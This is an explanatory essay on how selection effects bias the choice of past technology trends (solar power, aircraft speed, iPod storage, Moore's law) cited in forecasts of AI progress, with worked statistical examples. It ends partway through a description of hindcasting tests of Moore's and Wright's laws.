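# Selection effects in choosing past technology trends as reference cases for AI

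## Which past technology trends are cited in arguments about AI?

People arguing about how far and how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance often cite the history of another technology. Someone who expects AI to keep improving at its recent pace may mention solar power, which for years grew faster than official projections. Someone who expects AI to level off may mention aircraft, whose top speed rose for decades and then stopped rising. Each of these is a reference case, a past trend cited as a guide to how a present one will go. People tend to remember such cases because of how they ended, which makes it hard to tell from them how often trends continue or stop.

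Trends matter more in the debate about AI than they once did. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, recalls that for a long time many people dismissed human-level AI within a few decades as armchair speculation and wanted more solid evidence, such as clear empirical trends. He has some conservative instincts himself, but he doubts that they still favour long timelines, as they may have done five or ten years ago. Much of the current argument centres on the time horizon that METR, a research organisation, publishes for AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate, and it has grown roughly exponentially.

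### Exponential growth, S-curves and the outside view

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each equal period. People usually state the pace as a doubling time. If a quantity starts at x₀ and doubles every T years, its value after t years is x₀ · 2^(t/T). A quantity that grows 10% a year doubles in a little over seven years, and one that grows 41% a year doubles about every two. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Arguments about AI are therefore often about whether such a line will stay straight.

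Exponential growth has to slow eventually. A population of 1,000 people growing at 0.9% a year would have as many people as there are atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years. The usual alternative is the S-curve, or sigmoid, which starts like an exponential, then slows and levels off. In its logistic form, the quantity at time t is x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, when the quantity is half of K. The growth rate at any moment is r(1 − x/K), so the quantity still grows at 99% of its early rate when it is at 1% of the ceiling, and at 90% when it is at 10%. Data from only this early period look very close to exponential and provide almost no basis for estimating K.

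A forecaster who wants to know when growth will slow can study its causes and work out what will run short. The alternative, called the outside view, is to forecast from how similar cases turned out, without modelling the causes. For example, a town that wants to know how long its new tram line will take to build can go through the construction schedule or look at how long tram lines took in other towns. Those other lines are its reference class, the set of similar past cases from which a forecaster takes a rate or a range of outcomes.

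It is fairly clear what belongs in the reference class for tram lines but not for AI, and some people doubt that the method applies to AI at all. *Lizka's Quick takes*, a thread of short notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who objects to carrying the outside view across processes with very different internal causes. When people reason by resemblance in such cases, he says, "it is not at all clear what is similar to what". AI progress may resemble the spread of solar panels, the speed of aircraft, or neither, and people who cite a single reference case have usually already chosen an answer without saying so.

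### Trends that outlasted the forecasts

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, has a short list of cases that support expecting a trend to continue. Alexander is responding to a common objection to extending AI trends upward, that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. He agrees that they do, but disputes the inference that a trend will flatten about now because it will flatten some day, and he gives joke prizes to people who made that inference too early.

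The United Nations' projections of birth rates in countries where the rate is falling take third place. The UN kept projecting that the fall would slow, but the rates kept falling at a constant pace. Alexander grants that birth rates must level off at some point and thinks this may have happened in South Korea last year, though not yet in Colombia or Chile. This example concerns a social statistic and has little to do with technology. It shows how natural it feels to forecasters to draw a curve easing off just after the last data point.

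Solar power comes second. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a World Energy Outlook every year, and Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made a chart comparing its successive projections of solar installations with what the world actually installed. Installations rose steeply, while each projection started from the latest figure and then ran flat or fell. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the baseline in the 2018 edition had yearly additions declining until 2035, to 90 gigawatts. The energy researcher Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, found this puzzling, because the cost of solar panels has historically fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. Two decades of flat installations at around 100 gigawatts a year would still add 2,000 gigawatts, which would make panels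 much cheaper and should increase demand. Koomey also explains that the baseline is a policy scenario, a point that people who share the chart tend to leave out. It assumes that governments keep their present policies and renew them when they expire, so it is a little unfair to score it as a plain prediction. Koomey doesn't think this justifies the IEA's projections, because if policy alone had driven the past decade's growth, keeping the policies should have kept the growth.

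The leading example is a 2026 paper in which a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and projected future progress. According to Alexander, the next model release exceeded that projection.

Alexander concludes from the three cases only that an exponential that must eventually flatten need not do so just when someone analyses it. He doesn't base his own view of AI on them. Where forecasters understand the process behind a trend, he wants them to model it, as they can with an epidemic once they know how fast the disease spreads and how many people remain susceptible. He falls back on the Lindy rule, the assumption that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far, only where nobody understands the process.

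### Trends that stopped

The same essay includes one of the standard cases on the other side, the air speed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it approached its limits, and then a better one replaced it, so the overall rise was a series of S-curves. The last generation, which Alexander identifies as ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop anything better, and the record still stands. Alexander thinks a smart engineer could have worked out the limit and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next step. He may be right, but he names nobody who did both at the time, and it is easy to explain why a trend stopped after it has happened.

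Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists sceptical of much AI forecasting, also use aircraft, alongside computer processors. Manufacturers spent years raising clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs through each second. In the 2000s they decided that further increases cost too much and were mostly pointless, since the processor no longer limited the performance of the whole machine. They stopped competing on clock speed, and the pressure to raise it disappeared at once. Aircraft speeds levelled off in the 1970s for more complicated reasons, but mainly because buyers cared more about fuel than about speed. The United States in effect banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the fastest aircraft are military and the ban doesn't apply to them. In neither case could anyone have predicted from the trend line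 that measured performance would plateau, meaning go years without improving.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 conclusion about AI was less definite than those examples might suggest. They thought scaling, the practice of improving AI models by making them larger and training them on more data with more computation, might have a couple of orders of magnitude left or might already be over, depending on a business decision that outsiders could hardly foresee. (On other grounds, they gave scaling alone virtually no chance of producing artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that could do most of what people can.) Opinion moved toward theirs late that year, when the press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models, but they stayed uncertain. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor called it premature to declare model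 scaling dead, and repeated that whether scaling makes business sense matters more than whether it is technically feasible. Citing clock speed as evidence that AI is about to stall therefore goes further than they did.

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) lists "exponentialism", which is assuming that an exponential that supports one's argument will continue. He gives an example from his time running the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, when he had to help raise money for more than 90 research groups. He liked to show sponsors how much music storage an iPod had for $400 or less, which went from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. Then he would extrapolate a few years and ask what everyone would do with all that memory in their pockets.

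Brooks writes that the trend in iPod storage implied a $400 iPod with 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The top iPhone that year cost much more than $400 and held 256 gigabytes. His figure assumes that storage doubled every year, which is slightly too fast, since his own data show four doublings in five years. At that slower pace, the extrapolation gives about 41,000 gigabytes, still 160 times what the iPhone held. Brooks says the growth stopped once a device could hold any reasonable person's music, apps, photos and videos. He says exponentials can collapse when they reach a physical limit or when nobody has an economic reason to continue them.

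His application to AI is a separate and shakier step. He writes that many people took the success of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) to mean that AI performance would keep growing exponentially. He saw it as an isolated event, 30 years in the making, and knew of no law that predicted when the next would come. Alexander dates the dramatic improvement of AI from that same year, 2017. The iPod trend ended because buyers had enough storage, which doesn't help us predict when buyers will have enough AI.

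Brooks's writing also shows how much the choice of case depends on the writer's point. In November 2004, while the iPod series was still climbing, Brooks published "The Other Exponentials", a column about the many technologies besides computer chips that were improving very quickly. The 2017 essay mentions solar power in a passage about technologies that disappoint at first and later exceed the original expectations.

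Other lists of flattening trends give less supporting detail. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites human population, which is starting to follow an S-curve, and the number of scientific papers, which is starting to flatten. The post concedes that the relevant question is when the trend will flatten for AI, and a list of other things that flattened doesn't help much to answer it.

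Both sceptics and optimists about AI cite Moore's law. Gordon Moore originally said that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and by Brooks's account this held for 50 years, with the doubling time stretching from one year to more than two. According to the magazine Asterisk, whether the law has ended depends on the measure. The cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen to a level last seen around 2005, so by price, which was part of Moore's original criterion, the law ended more than a decade ago. But the density of transistors on the best available chips is still growing exponentially. *Scaling Laws and Likely Limits to AI*, another forum post, uses processors to argue for optimism. It argues that when a metric differs from what people want, developers who hit a limit on the metric can still pursue what people want by another route. A sceptic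 can therefore accurately cite processors by clock speed or price, and an optimist can accurately cite them by density.

### An exchange about whether "the curve will continue"

In August 2025 Lizka argued that people who extrapolated AI trends did not get good answers by accident. She was responding to a claim she kept seeing, that these people were misguided and had been lucky, because the trends they relied on had since hit limits. In her account, critics who say that whatever is driving a trend has built-in limits are often right, as when there is no more room for transistors or companies run short of good training data. But then something unexpected fills the gap, and the quantity people care about keeps rising roughly as the naive forecast predicted. The overall curve is a stack of S-curves. She thinks people overrate obstacles because they can see them but can't yet see the ways around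 them.

She acknowledged limits to this. Some things are bounded, such as the spread of a disease, and nobody should expect a growing baby to weigh trillions of pounds by age ten.

The replies disputed how general the claim was. One commenter offered world population since the year 1000, which looks exponential on a chart although there are good reasons to think it won't continue that way. Someone answered that predictions of an end to exponential population growth have a notoriously bad record. Another reply said that the growth rate peaked about 60 years ago and that the total has since risen almost linearly, by a billion people every twelve years or so. I doubt either side could have won, because the answer depends on whether the chart covers a thousand years or sixty.

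Another commenter pointed out that a stack of S-curves has flat stretches, and that Lizka's account doesn't determine how long they last. The commenter noted that AI had gone through "winters", periods when progress and interest fell away, and that these had lasted decades. A reply gave the usual dates, 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, and noted that the winters are hard to see on a graph of computer chess performance. That is a fair point about chess, where computers kept improving, but graphs of other abilities might look different.

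Lizka then restated her position more modestly. She said that explanations of what drives a trend are usually incomplete, so it makes sense to put some weight on the curve continuing, over the range that people care about, to counterbalance stories about bottlenecks. She added that this approach "has performed well". One participant asked which reference class of trends this is true for, and how true it is. This person wrote that the disagreement is about how much weight to give the trend, since nobody could object to "some weight". An observer in 2009 who put a lot of weight on the past trend of Spain's gross domestic product would have been badly wrong about the following ten years.

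### Showing that something can happen and showing how often it does

The question put to Lizka shows that people use reference cases in two ways. One is to show that an outcome is possible. One good case is enough for that, and further cases of the same sort add little. Solar power shows that a trend can continue well past the point where an expert body projects it will level off, and clock speed shows that a long, steady trend can stop with no warning in the data. Solar power is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a trend must be about to bend because it has already gone absurdly far, and clock speed is a counterexample to the claim that a trend will hold because it has held for decades.

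At other times people want to show how often an outcome happens, which requires knowing about the cases that went the other way. To claim that trends usually continue past their predicted end, one would have to know how many such predictions people made and how many came true. Alexander gave his prizes only to predictions of flattening that came too early, so his list couldn't include one that came at the right time. Brooks told the story of the iPod because his extrapolation had failed so badly. Neither claims to have measured a rate, and their examples are enough to show that such outcomes can happen.

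Writers still make claims about rates, usually in passing. "Has performed well" is one example, and Brooks makes another such claim when he writes that people have repeatedly overestimated AI, in the 1960s, in the 1980s and, he believed, in 2017. Narayanan and colleagues say that industry leaders have a poor record of predicting AI, citing the decade of over-optimism about self-driving cars. They do acknowledge the gap in the evidence, suggesting that someone should systematically analyse every prediction about AI that prominent insiders made over the past ten years. In June 2024 a reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, objected that the errors had gone both ways, because experts had failed to foresee the jump in what language models could do. Another comment said that the errors had mostly been underestimates for ten years.

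Some writers confidently claim that people overestimate AI, and others that people underestimate it. Each relies on a few cases they happened to remember. Whether such lists can be used to estimate how often trends continue or stop depends on how the cases got onto them.

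## How does picking well-known trends bias the conclusion?

Political scientists and management researchers know this problem from studying countries and companies. Their examples show what goes wrong when an analyst sees some cases only because of how they turned out.

### How outcomes decide which cases people see

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases for their outcomes and then tallying those outcomes. The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined research on why some developing countries grew so quickly. Scholars usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled workers' organisations during the years of fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

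Geddes scored each developing country for labour repression, from 1 (free unions, and strikes that are legal and fairly common) to 4 (banned or wholly controlled unions, or severe violence against workers). She compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. In East Asia, countries with more repression grew faster, and the scores accounted for 56% of the variation in growth rates. In the wider developing world, the scores accounted for only 7%, and countries with more repression grew slightly slower. Slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones. Geddes doesn't claim to have shown that repression is irrelevant, because her simple test leaves out everything else that affects growth.

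The East Asian result is more instructive for technology because the specialists who studied that region wrote about the countries they knew, without setting out to choose fast growers. Those countries happened to grow at 5.2% a year on average, compared with 2.2% for Latin American countries and 1.0% for African ones, so choosing by region had nearly the same effect as choosing by growth. Someone who knows computing well and takes reference cases from it will likewise end up with unusually fast trends without looking for them.

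Survivorship bias arises when failures drop out of the record, as they sometimes do, before an analyst can choose among the cases. *Selection bias*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, tells the usual story about Abraham Wald, a statistician who studied the damage on wartime bombers that had returned from their missions. He advised adding armour where the returning planes had no holes, since planes hit there had not come back.

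Jerker Denrell made a similar argument about companies in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers see and learn from companies that are still in business, and books and the business press focus further on the successful ones. A risky practice can therefore look good even if it doesn't improve performance on average. Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn 5% a year. Another 100 firms gamble, and half of them earn 15% while the other half lose 5% and close. Both groups average 5%, but among the surviving firms, the gamblers earn three times as much as the cautious ones.

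Denrell thought statistical techniques could correct for missing failures if they were the only problem (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). He thought psychological biases did more harm, because people misjudge failed companies even when they know as much about them as about successful ones. Adding a few forgotten trends to a list may therefore not be enough if readers still find the famous ones more convincing.

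### Trends remembered because they beat the forecasts

Solar power is a popular example largely because installations kept exceeding official projections. Technologies that levelled off when experts said they would are much less interesting, so few people cite them. Relying on well-known examples therefore makes trends look more likely to outlast predictions of their end than they really are.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that forecasters expect 1,000 trends to flatten, but 300 continue and 700 flatten. If 10% of the trends that continued become famous, and 1% of those that flattened do, there will be 30 famous trends that continued and 7 that flattened. Someone who studied only the famous trends would find that 81% had continued, compared with 30% of all 1,000 trends.

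The bias is easiest to see in odds. The true odds that a trend continues are 300 to 700. Trends that continued are ten times as likely to be famous, so the odds among famous trends are ten times as high, at 3,000 to 700, or 30 to 7. A longer list doesn't reduce the bias. With 10,000 trends in the same proportions, 300 of the 370 famous ones would have continued, which is still 81%.

Dividing the odds by the same factor of ten would undo the bias, but nobody knows whether ten is the right factor, so the list of 37 is consistent with a very wide range of true rates. If trends that continued and trends that didn't were equally likely to become famous, the true rate would be about 81%. If those that continued were a hundred times as likely to become famous, it would be about 4%. For Scott Alexander's joke prizes the factor is effectively infinite, so his list is consistent with any true rate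 above zero.

There is some evidence, though not from technology, that public information underrepresents failure. *The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler et al., 2026) found that people underestimate how often things go wrong in more than 30 areas of life. For every three species that go extinct, for example, the public knows of one. The researchers attribute this to people reporting failures less than successes. *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes how they compared mentions of failure and success in about 2.4 million news articles. Participants underestimated failure even in competitive sport, where every win is someone else's loss. Their estimates got worse when the researchers showed them reviews or headlines that played down failure, and better when the material reflected the true rate.

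It isn't clear how this applies to technology trends. A flattening cost curve may embarrass the company that promised it wouldn't flatten, but not the expert who predicted it would. The study's participants were also mostly Western and educated. The study makes it plausible that success stories circulate more widely than failures, but it can't establish a factor of ten, or any other number, for technology.

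### Trends remembered because they stopped

The air speed record and iPod storage are memorable for the opposite reason. They rose quickly for long enough that people expected them to keep rising, and then they stopped. A trend that keeps going attracts less of this attention, so a collection of famous disappointments overstates how often trends stop. The table applies this to the same 1,000 invented trends, with the two chances of becoming famous swapped.

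| | Continued | Flattened | Share that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 trends | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Famous trends, if 10% of those that continued and 1% of those that flattened become famous | 30 | 7 | 81% |
| Famous trends, if 1% of those that continued and 10% of those that flattened become famous | 3 | 70 | 4% |

Two people could therefore study the same history honestly, and one could conclude that 81% of such trends continue while the other concludes that 4% do. An AI optimist who reads mostly about failed forecasts of decline and a sceptic who reads mostly about failed promises are in roughly this position. They could exchange examples for a long time without either learning that the true figure is 30%.

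Whether a trend counts as having stopped can also depend on when someone looks. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that inflation would come under control as competing groups learned that pushing for more money was futile. He based this on Chile, where inflation fell from 84% in 1955 to 5% in 1960 and was 10% in 1961, the last year in his data. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that the groups had learned this. She thinks the two low years are best explained by the policies of a conservative president elected with 31% of the vote, and that a more cautious observer would have hesitated to base a theory on them even at the time.

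A technology chart that ends during a flat stretch can lead to the same mistake. The flat stretch may be the beginning of a plateau or a gap between two generations of the technology, and a writer looking for examples of trends that stopped will be tempted to treat it as a plateau. A chart that ends just after a jump can cause the opposite error by making the trend look healthier than it may turn out to be, and people tend to write about a trend just after a striking change.

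Choosing cases by outcome also makes it hard to learn why trends stop. Geddes illustrates the problem with Theda Skocpol's work on the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, which treats foreign military threats as a major cause of revolution. Geddes looked for Latin American countries that had lost a war, with an invasion or a loss of territory, and where the other conditions in Skocpol's theory seemed to hold. She found eight such defeats, and only one, Bolivia's in 1935, was followed by a revolution within twenty years. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without such a defeat. Geddes doesn't regard this as a definitive refutation, partly because she had not drawn her cases at random either.

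Explanations of plateaus have the same weakness. Aircraft speed and iPod storage both levelled off largely because buyers stopped wanting more, but these two cases aren't enough to tell whether falling demand is a good warning sign of a plateau. Testing that would also require looking at trends that kept improving even though buyers seemed to have enough.

### Fast trends followed forward

A different bias, caused by regression to the mean, affects trends that people choose for their speed before the outcome is known. Cases picked for an extreme past result tend to be less extreme afterwards. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compare this to the supposed curse of the cover of *Time* magazine. Public figures who appear there often suffer a setback soon afterwards, as one would expect if they got onto the cover when things were going unusually well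 for them.

Measurement error alone can produce part of the effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true improvement rates of technologies average 7% a year with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and that measurement adds random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Someone then picks a technology because its measured rate is 20%. Its true rate could be about that high, or it could be lower and the error could have raised the measurement. Upward errors are common enough that the second explanation deserves a lot of weight.

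If both spreads follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the calculation is short. The share of the variation in measured rates that reflects real differences is 4² / (4² + 3²) = 16/25, or 0.64. The measured rate is 13 points above the average, and one should expect 64% of that gap to be real:

7 + 0.64 × (20 − 7) ≈ 15.3

The best estimate of the true rate is therefore about 15.3%, give or take 2.4 points, and the chance that it is 20% or more is about one in forty. A second measurement with independent errors would probably be lower than the first, so a chart of the two would seem to show the technology slowing down even though its true rate had not changed.

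The size of the correction depends mostly on the quality of the data. If the error had a spread of 1 point instead of 3, the estimate would be 19.2%, close to the measured 20%. A rate calculated from three years of scattered prices needs a much larger correction than one calculated from forty years of consistent measurements. The calculation also assumes that very fast technologies are as rare as a normal distribution implies. If a small group of technologies improves much faster than the rest, a measured 20% is better evidence that the technology is one of them.

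True rates also change, so measurement error isn't the only cause. Pritchett and Summers studied growth in income per person in up to 142 countries and found that each extra percentage point of growth in one decade predicted only about 0.3 extra points in the next, and 0.2 or less further ahead. Growth rates averaged 2% a year with a spread of 2 points, so a country that had been growing at 9% was far outside the usual range. With no other information, a rough forecast for its next decade would be 2 + 0.3 × 7, or about 4%.

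Forecasters rarely predicted such low growth. Pritchett and Summers cite the economist Paul Samuelson, whose 1961 textbook gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s, and the widespread belief in the late 1980s that Japan would keep outcompeting the world. They were writing about China and India, and they noted that a sharp slowdown in China was not inevitable. Slow growth can also regress toward the average. Many people were very pessimistic about Africa in the early 2000s, but within a decade African countries made up most of the world's fastest-growing economies.

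The figure of 0.3 needs checking before anyone applies it to technologies. Moore's law, measured by chip density, is an obvious exception. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes its growth as remarkably steady for nearly half a century, at around 35% a year compounded continuously, which is 41% in ordinary yearly terms, or a doubling about every two years. It would be unheard of for a country to grow at such a rate for that long. Anyone who picked Moore's law for its speed in the 1970s and followed it forward would have seen little regression for decades.

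To judge how unusual Moore's law is, we also need to know how quickly ordinary technologies improve. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) sorts about five million US patents into 1,757 technology areas and estimates how quickly each improves. The researchers had direct performance measurements for only 30 technologies. They used these to fit an equation that predicts a technology's improvement rate from how central its patents are in the citation network, then applied it to all the others. The individual estimates may be far off, and so may any average or spread calculated from them.

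### Moore's law as a yardstick of stagnation

The danger of following fast trends forward in time is clearest in arguments that technological progress in general is slowing, which usually compare the past and present growth of some well-known measure. In the 2019 Marginal Revolution blog post *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, the economist Tyler Cowen announced a paper on the question, written with Ben Southwood, and mentioned crop yields, life expectancy and Moore's law among its data. Bloom and colleagues use the same three areas as case studies.

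Moore's law is famous because it was such a success, which makes it a biased yardstick. It became prominent during the decades when chips were improving fastest, and many of the people now writing about stagnation grew up in those decades. They could have chosen the price of sending a parcel across a continent, but that never improved a millionfold and so never became famous. If the yardstick is the fastest-moving measure of the past fifty years, the next fifty will probably look disappointing even if technology as a whole does just as well, because the new successes will be in areas that weren't famous when the writer chose what to measure.

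Solar power could produce the same error in about forty years. A future economist might choose its cost as a measure of progress because it had fallen so quickly, notice that it had levelled off, and conclude that innovation was drying up. But the fall in solar costs was never typical of energy technology.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that if Bloom and colleagues had lived one or two hundred years earlier, they would have had to study mechanical gears, electromechanical relays or vacuum tubes, because nobody knew in advance that transistors would make these obsolete. A study of gears would have missed most of what happened next in computing.

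Casual impressions have the opposite bias. People notice smartphones and rapid vaccine development unprompted, but someone has to point out that roads and transport have hardly changed in decades, so people may overestimate how fast technology is moving now. Researchers who compare famous measures over time are likely to overestimate how much progress has slowed. These errors don't reliably cancel out, because they affect different people.

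Crop yields are a less arbitrary choice, because people have cared about growing more food for thousands of years. Even so, yields may seem like a natural measure of scientific progress partly because they rose so much in the recent past. The evidence that their growth has since slowed is also mixed. *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat kept growing by 1.5% a year from 1960, but that this took more and more research. Clancy's *Is Technological Progress Slowing?* reports a sharp slowdown in percentage growth, mostly because yields rose by a constant amount each year. A field that yields 2 tonnes and gains 0.05 tonnes a year is improving by 2.5%, but once it yields 4 tonnes the same gain is 1.25%. Someone who had drawn a straight line through the early yields would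 say that the trend had continued.

Vaccines are the exception. Like Moore's law, they would be chosen for their past success, so we should expect their later progress to look less impressive. Yet the development of Covid-19 vaccines persuaded some observers that technology was speeding up again. Regression to the mean is only a tendency, and some extreme cases become more extreme. The Covid-19 vaccines are also stronger evidence of progress than they would otherwise be, because choosing a technology for its past success tends to make its later progress look slower.

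However, selection doesn't refute the case for stagnation, and it may affect Bloom and colleagues' result in a slightly different way. They found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, not that density grew more slowly. Research productivity therefore fell by about 6.8% a year. The field's success may have helped produce this decline. Chips turned out to be useful for almost everything, which drew in a huge research effort, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity may have fallen so quickly because that effort grew so sharply. A less successful technology might not have attracted enough researchers to show the same decline.

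Bloom and colleagues chose their case studies for the quality of the data and acknowledged that these might not be representative. They therefore also looked at a large set of individual companies, and found research productivity falling in more than 85% of them, by around 10% a year on average. This is an improvement, but the data come from Compustat, which mostly covers companies listed on the stock market. Many companies get listed after a period of fast growth, so some of the decline could be regression to the mean. Their figures for the whole American economy don't depend on picking successful industries, and show research productivity falling by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Guzey and colleagues dispute those figures because they consider total factor productivity, the economic statistic behind them, a terrible measure of innovation.

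The most useful part of this argument for AI may be a remark by Nicholas Bloom that Guzey and colleagues quote from an interview with Cowen. Bloom said it seemed "pretty obvious that individual areas are going to slow down", and that the question was whether enough new fields were appearing to make up for it. If he is right, we should expect a long list of technologies that slowed whether or not overall progress continues. Such a list is evidence of what happens to individual technologies after their best years, but it provides very little evidence about whether something else will take over.

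### What a hand-picked case can still show

Suppose that only 5% of the trends that experts expect to flatten continue instead, and that an advocate can search 50 of them for one that continued. (These numbers are also invented.) If the outcomes are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The example will be real, but an audience that hears only about the success learns little from it, because the advocate would nearly always have found one.

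A trend that continued is much weaker evidence if an advocate searched for it than if somebody picked it at random. Suppose a listener can't decide whether 5% or 50% of trends continue. If somebody picks one trend at random and finds that it continued, the listener should move a good way toward 50%, because this result is ten times as likely at the higher rate. If an advocate searches 50 trends and presents one that continued, the listener should barely change their mind, because the advocate has a 92% chance of finding one at the 5% rate and is practically certain to find one at the 50% rate.

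If the advocate says how many trends they searched and how many continued, the search becomes useful again. Two or three successes out of 50 fit a continuation rate of 5% well and a rate of 50% extremely badly. Finding none out of 50 is also informative, because it would happen 8% of the time if the rate were 5% and about 60% of the time if the rate were 1%.

A hand-picked case is still enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Construction projects illustrate this unusually well because data also exist on the cases that weren't picked. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compares the expected and actual costs and benefits of public investments such as railways, bridges and dams. A light-rail line between Karlsruhe and Bretten in Germany cost 78% more than planned, but its benefits exceeded the estimate by 158%. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark went 45% over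 budget but had 90% more benefits than expected, which made it profitable. These two cases disprove the claim that a project can't recover from a large cost overrun.

But they are a poor guide to the next project that goes over budget. In 80% of the investments, larger benefits did not make up for the extra cost. Hirschman had also proposed that planners who underestimate costs tend to underestimate benefits by at least as much, so that their projects work out in the end, but Flyvbjerg and Bester rejected this based on their data. The true results may be even worse than their figures, because they could include only projects with reliable data, which the owners of bad projects often don't release.

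Geddes considers studies of cases picked for their outcomes ideal for working out in detail how something happened and for suggesting possible causes. She says they can also turn up anomalies that existing theories can't explain, but she objects to treating them as a test of a theory. The history of aircraft speed, for example, shows how a new type of engine can restart a trend and how a lack of buyers can end one. Similar causes are worth looking for in AI, whether or not aircraft are typical.

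The bias also depends on which population a claim is about. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, warns that disputes over the bias can get bogged down in disagreement about the appropriate frame of comparison. Studying only the fastest trends will mislead someone who wants to know how technologies in general develop, but it is the right approach for learning what happens to very fast trends. The trends must then be chosen by their speed at some past date and all of them followed, including the forgotten ones.

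## How well could trends be extrapolated across many technologies?

Researchers can test extrapolation on a large set of technologies rather than a collection of famous trends. They choose a past date for each technology, extend its trend from there and check what happened next. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for 62 technologies. The data are in the Performance Curve Database, an online collection at the Santa Fe Institute that gives each technology's inflation-adjusted unit cost by year and usually the number of units produced.

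The database includes transistors and solar panels, but also beer, refined sugar, aluminium and dozens of industrial chemicals, because the researchers took whatever usable series they could find in published sources. Few people would cite a chemical such as sodium chlorate in an argument about AI, which makes it a useful check on the cases they do cite.

Unit cost is a crude measure of progress because it misses changes in the product itself. Television sets have improved greatly in quality, and a transistor inside a modern chip differs from the separate component of the 1960s. These changes add noise to the cost figures, so forecasts would probably be more accurate with cleaner data.

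Nagy and colleagues found that computer hardware improves unusually fast, but that many other products also improve exponentially, only more slowly. Many people think of computing as a special case. The paper quotes Bill Gates, who said that exponential improvement is rare and that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model".

### Moore's law and Wright's law as formulas

The generalised form of Moore's law is the claim that a technology's unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. If the cost at the start is p₀, the cost after t years is

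p(t) = p₀ · e^(μt)

where μ, the drift, is negative when costs are falling. A drift of −0.10 means that costs fall about 9.5% a year, and the transistor's drift of −0.50 means that they fall about 39% a year.

Wright's law goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of the cost of aircraft. It is the claim that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If Z is cumulative production and p₁ is the cost of the first unit, then

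p = p₁ · Z^ω

where ω is negative, and each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^ω. For solar panels ω is about −0.38, so each doubling cuts the cost by about 23%.

Under Moore's law, progress comes with the passing of time, whereas Wright's law is usually read as "learning by doing", with costs falling because producers gain experience. If every factory making a product closed for ten years, its cost would keep falling under Moore's law but stay the same under Wright's law.

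In practice they are hard to tell apart, for a reason that Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r, so that Z(t) = Z₀ · e^(rt). Then t = ln(Z/Z₀)/r, and substituting this into Moore's law gives

p = p₀ · (Z/Z₀)^(μ/r)

which is Wright's law with ω = μ/r. As long as production grows at a steady percentage rate, anything that fits one law also fits the other.

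*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated μ, r and ω separately for 51 technologies. If Sahal is right, the last two columns of this table should match.

| Technology | Drift of cost, μ | Growth of cumulative production, r | μ/r | ω, estimated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.498 | 0.582 | −0.86 | −0.85 |
| Solar panels | −0.121 | 0.318 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
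| Beer (Japan) | −0.036 | 0.146 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| Laser diodes | −0.293 | 0.824 | −0.36 | −0.27 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | −0.038 | 0.357 | −0.11 | −0.07 |

The match is very close for transistors and solar panels but looser for laser diodes and wind turbines, the two technologies in the data whose cumulative production grew most unevenly.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested the laws by hindcasting, which means pretending to be at a past date, forecasting from only the data available then, and scoring the forecast against what followed. They worked through the following steps:

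1. Choose a technology and a year in its past.
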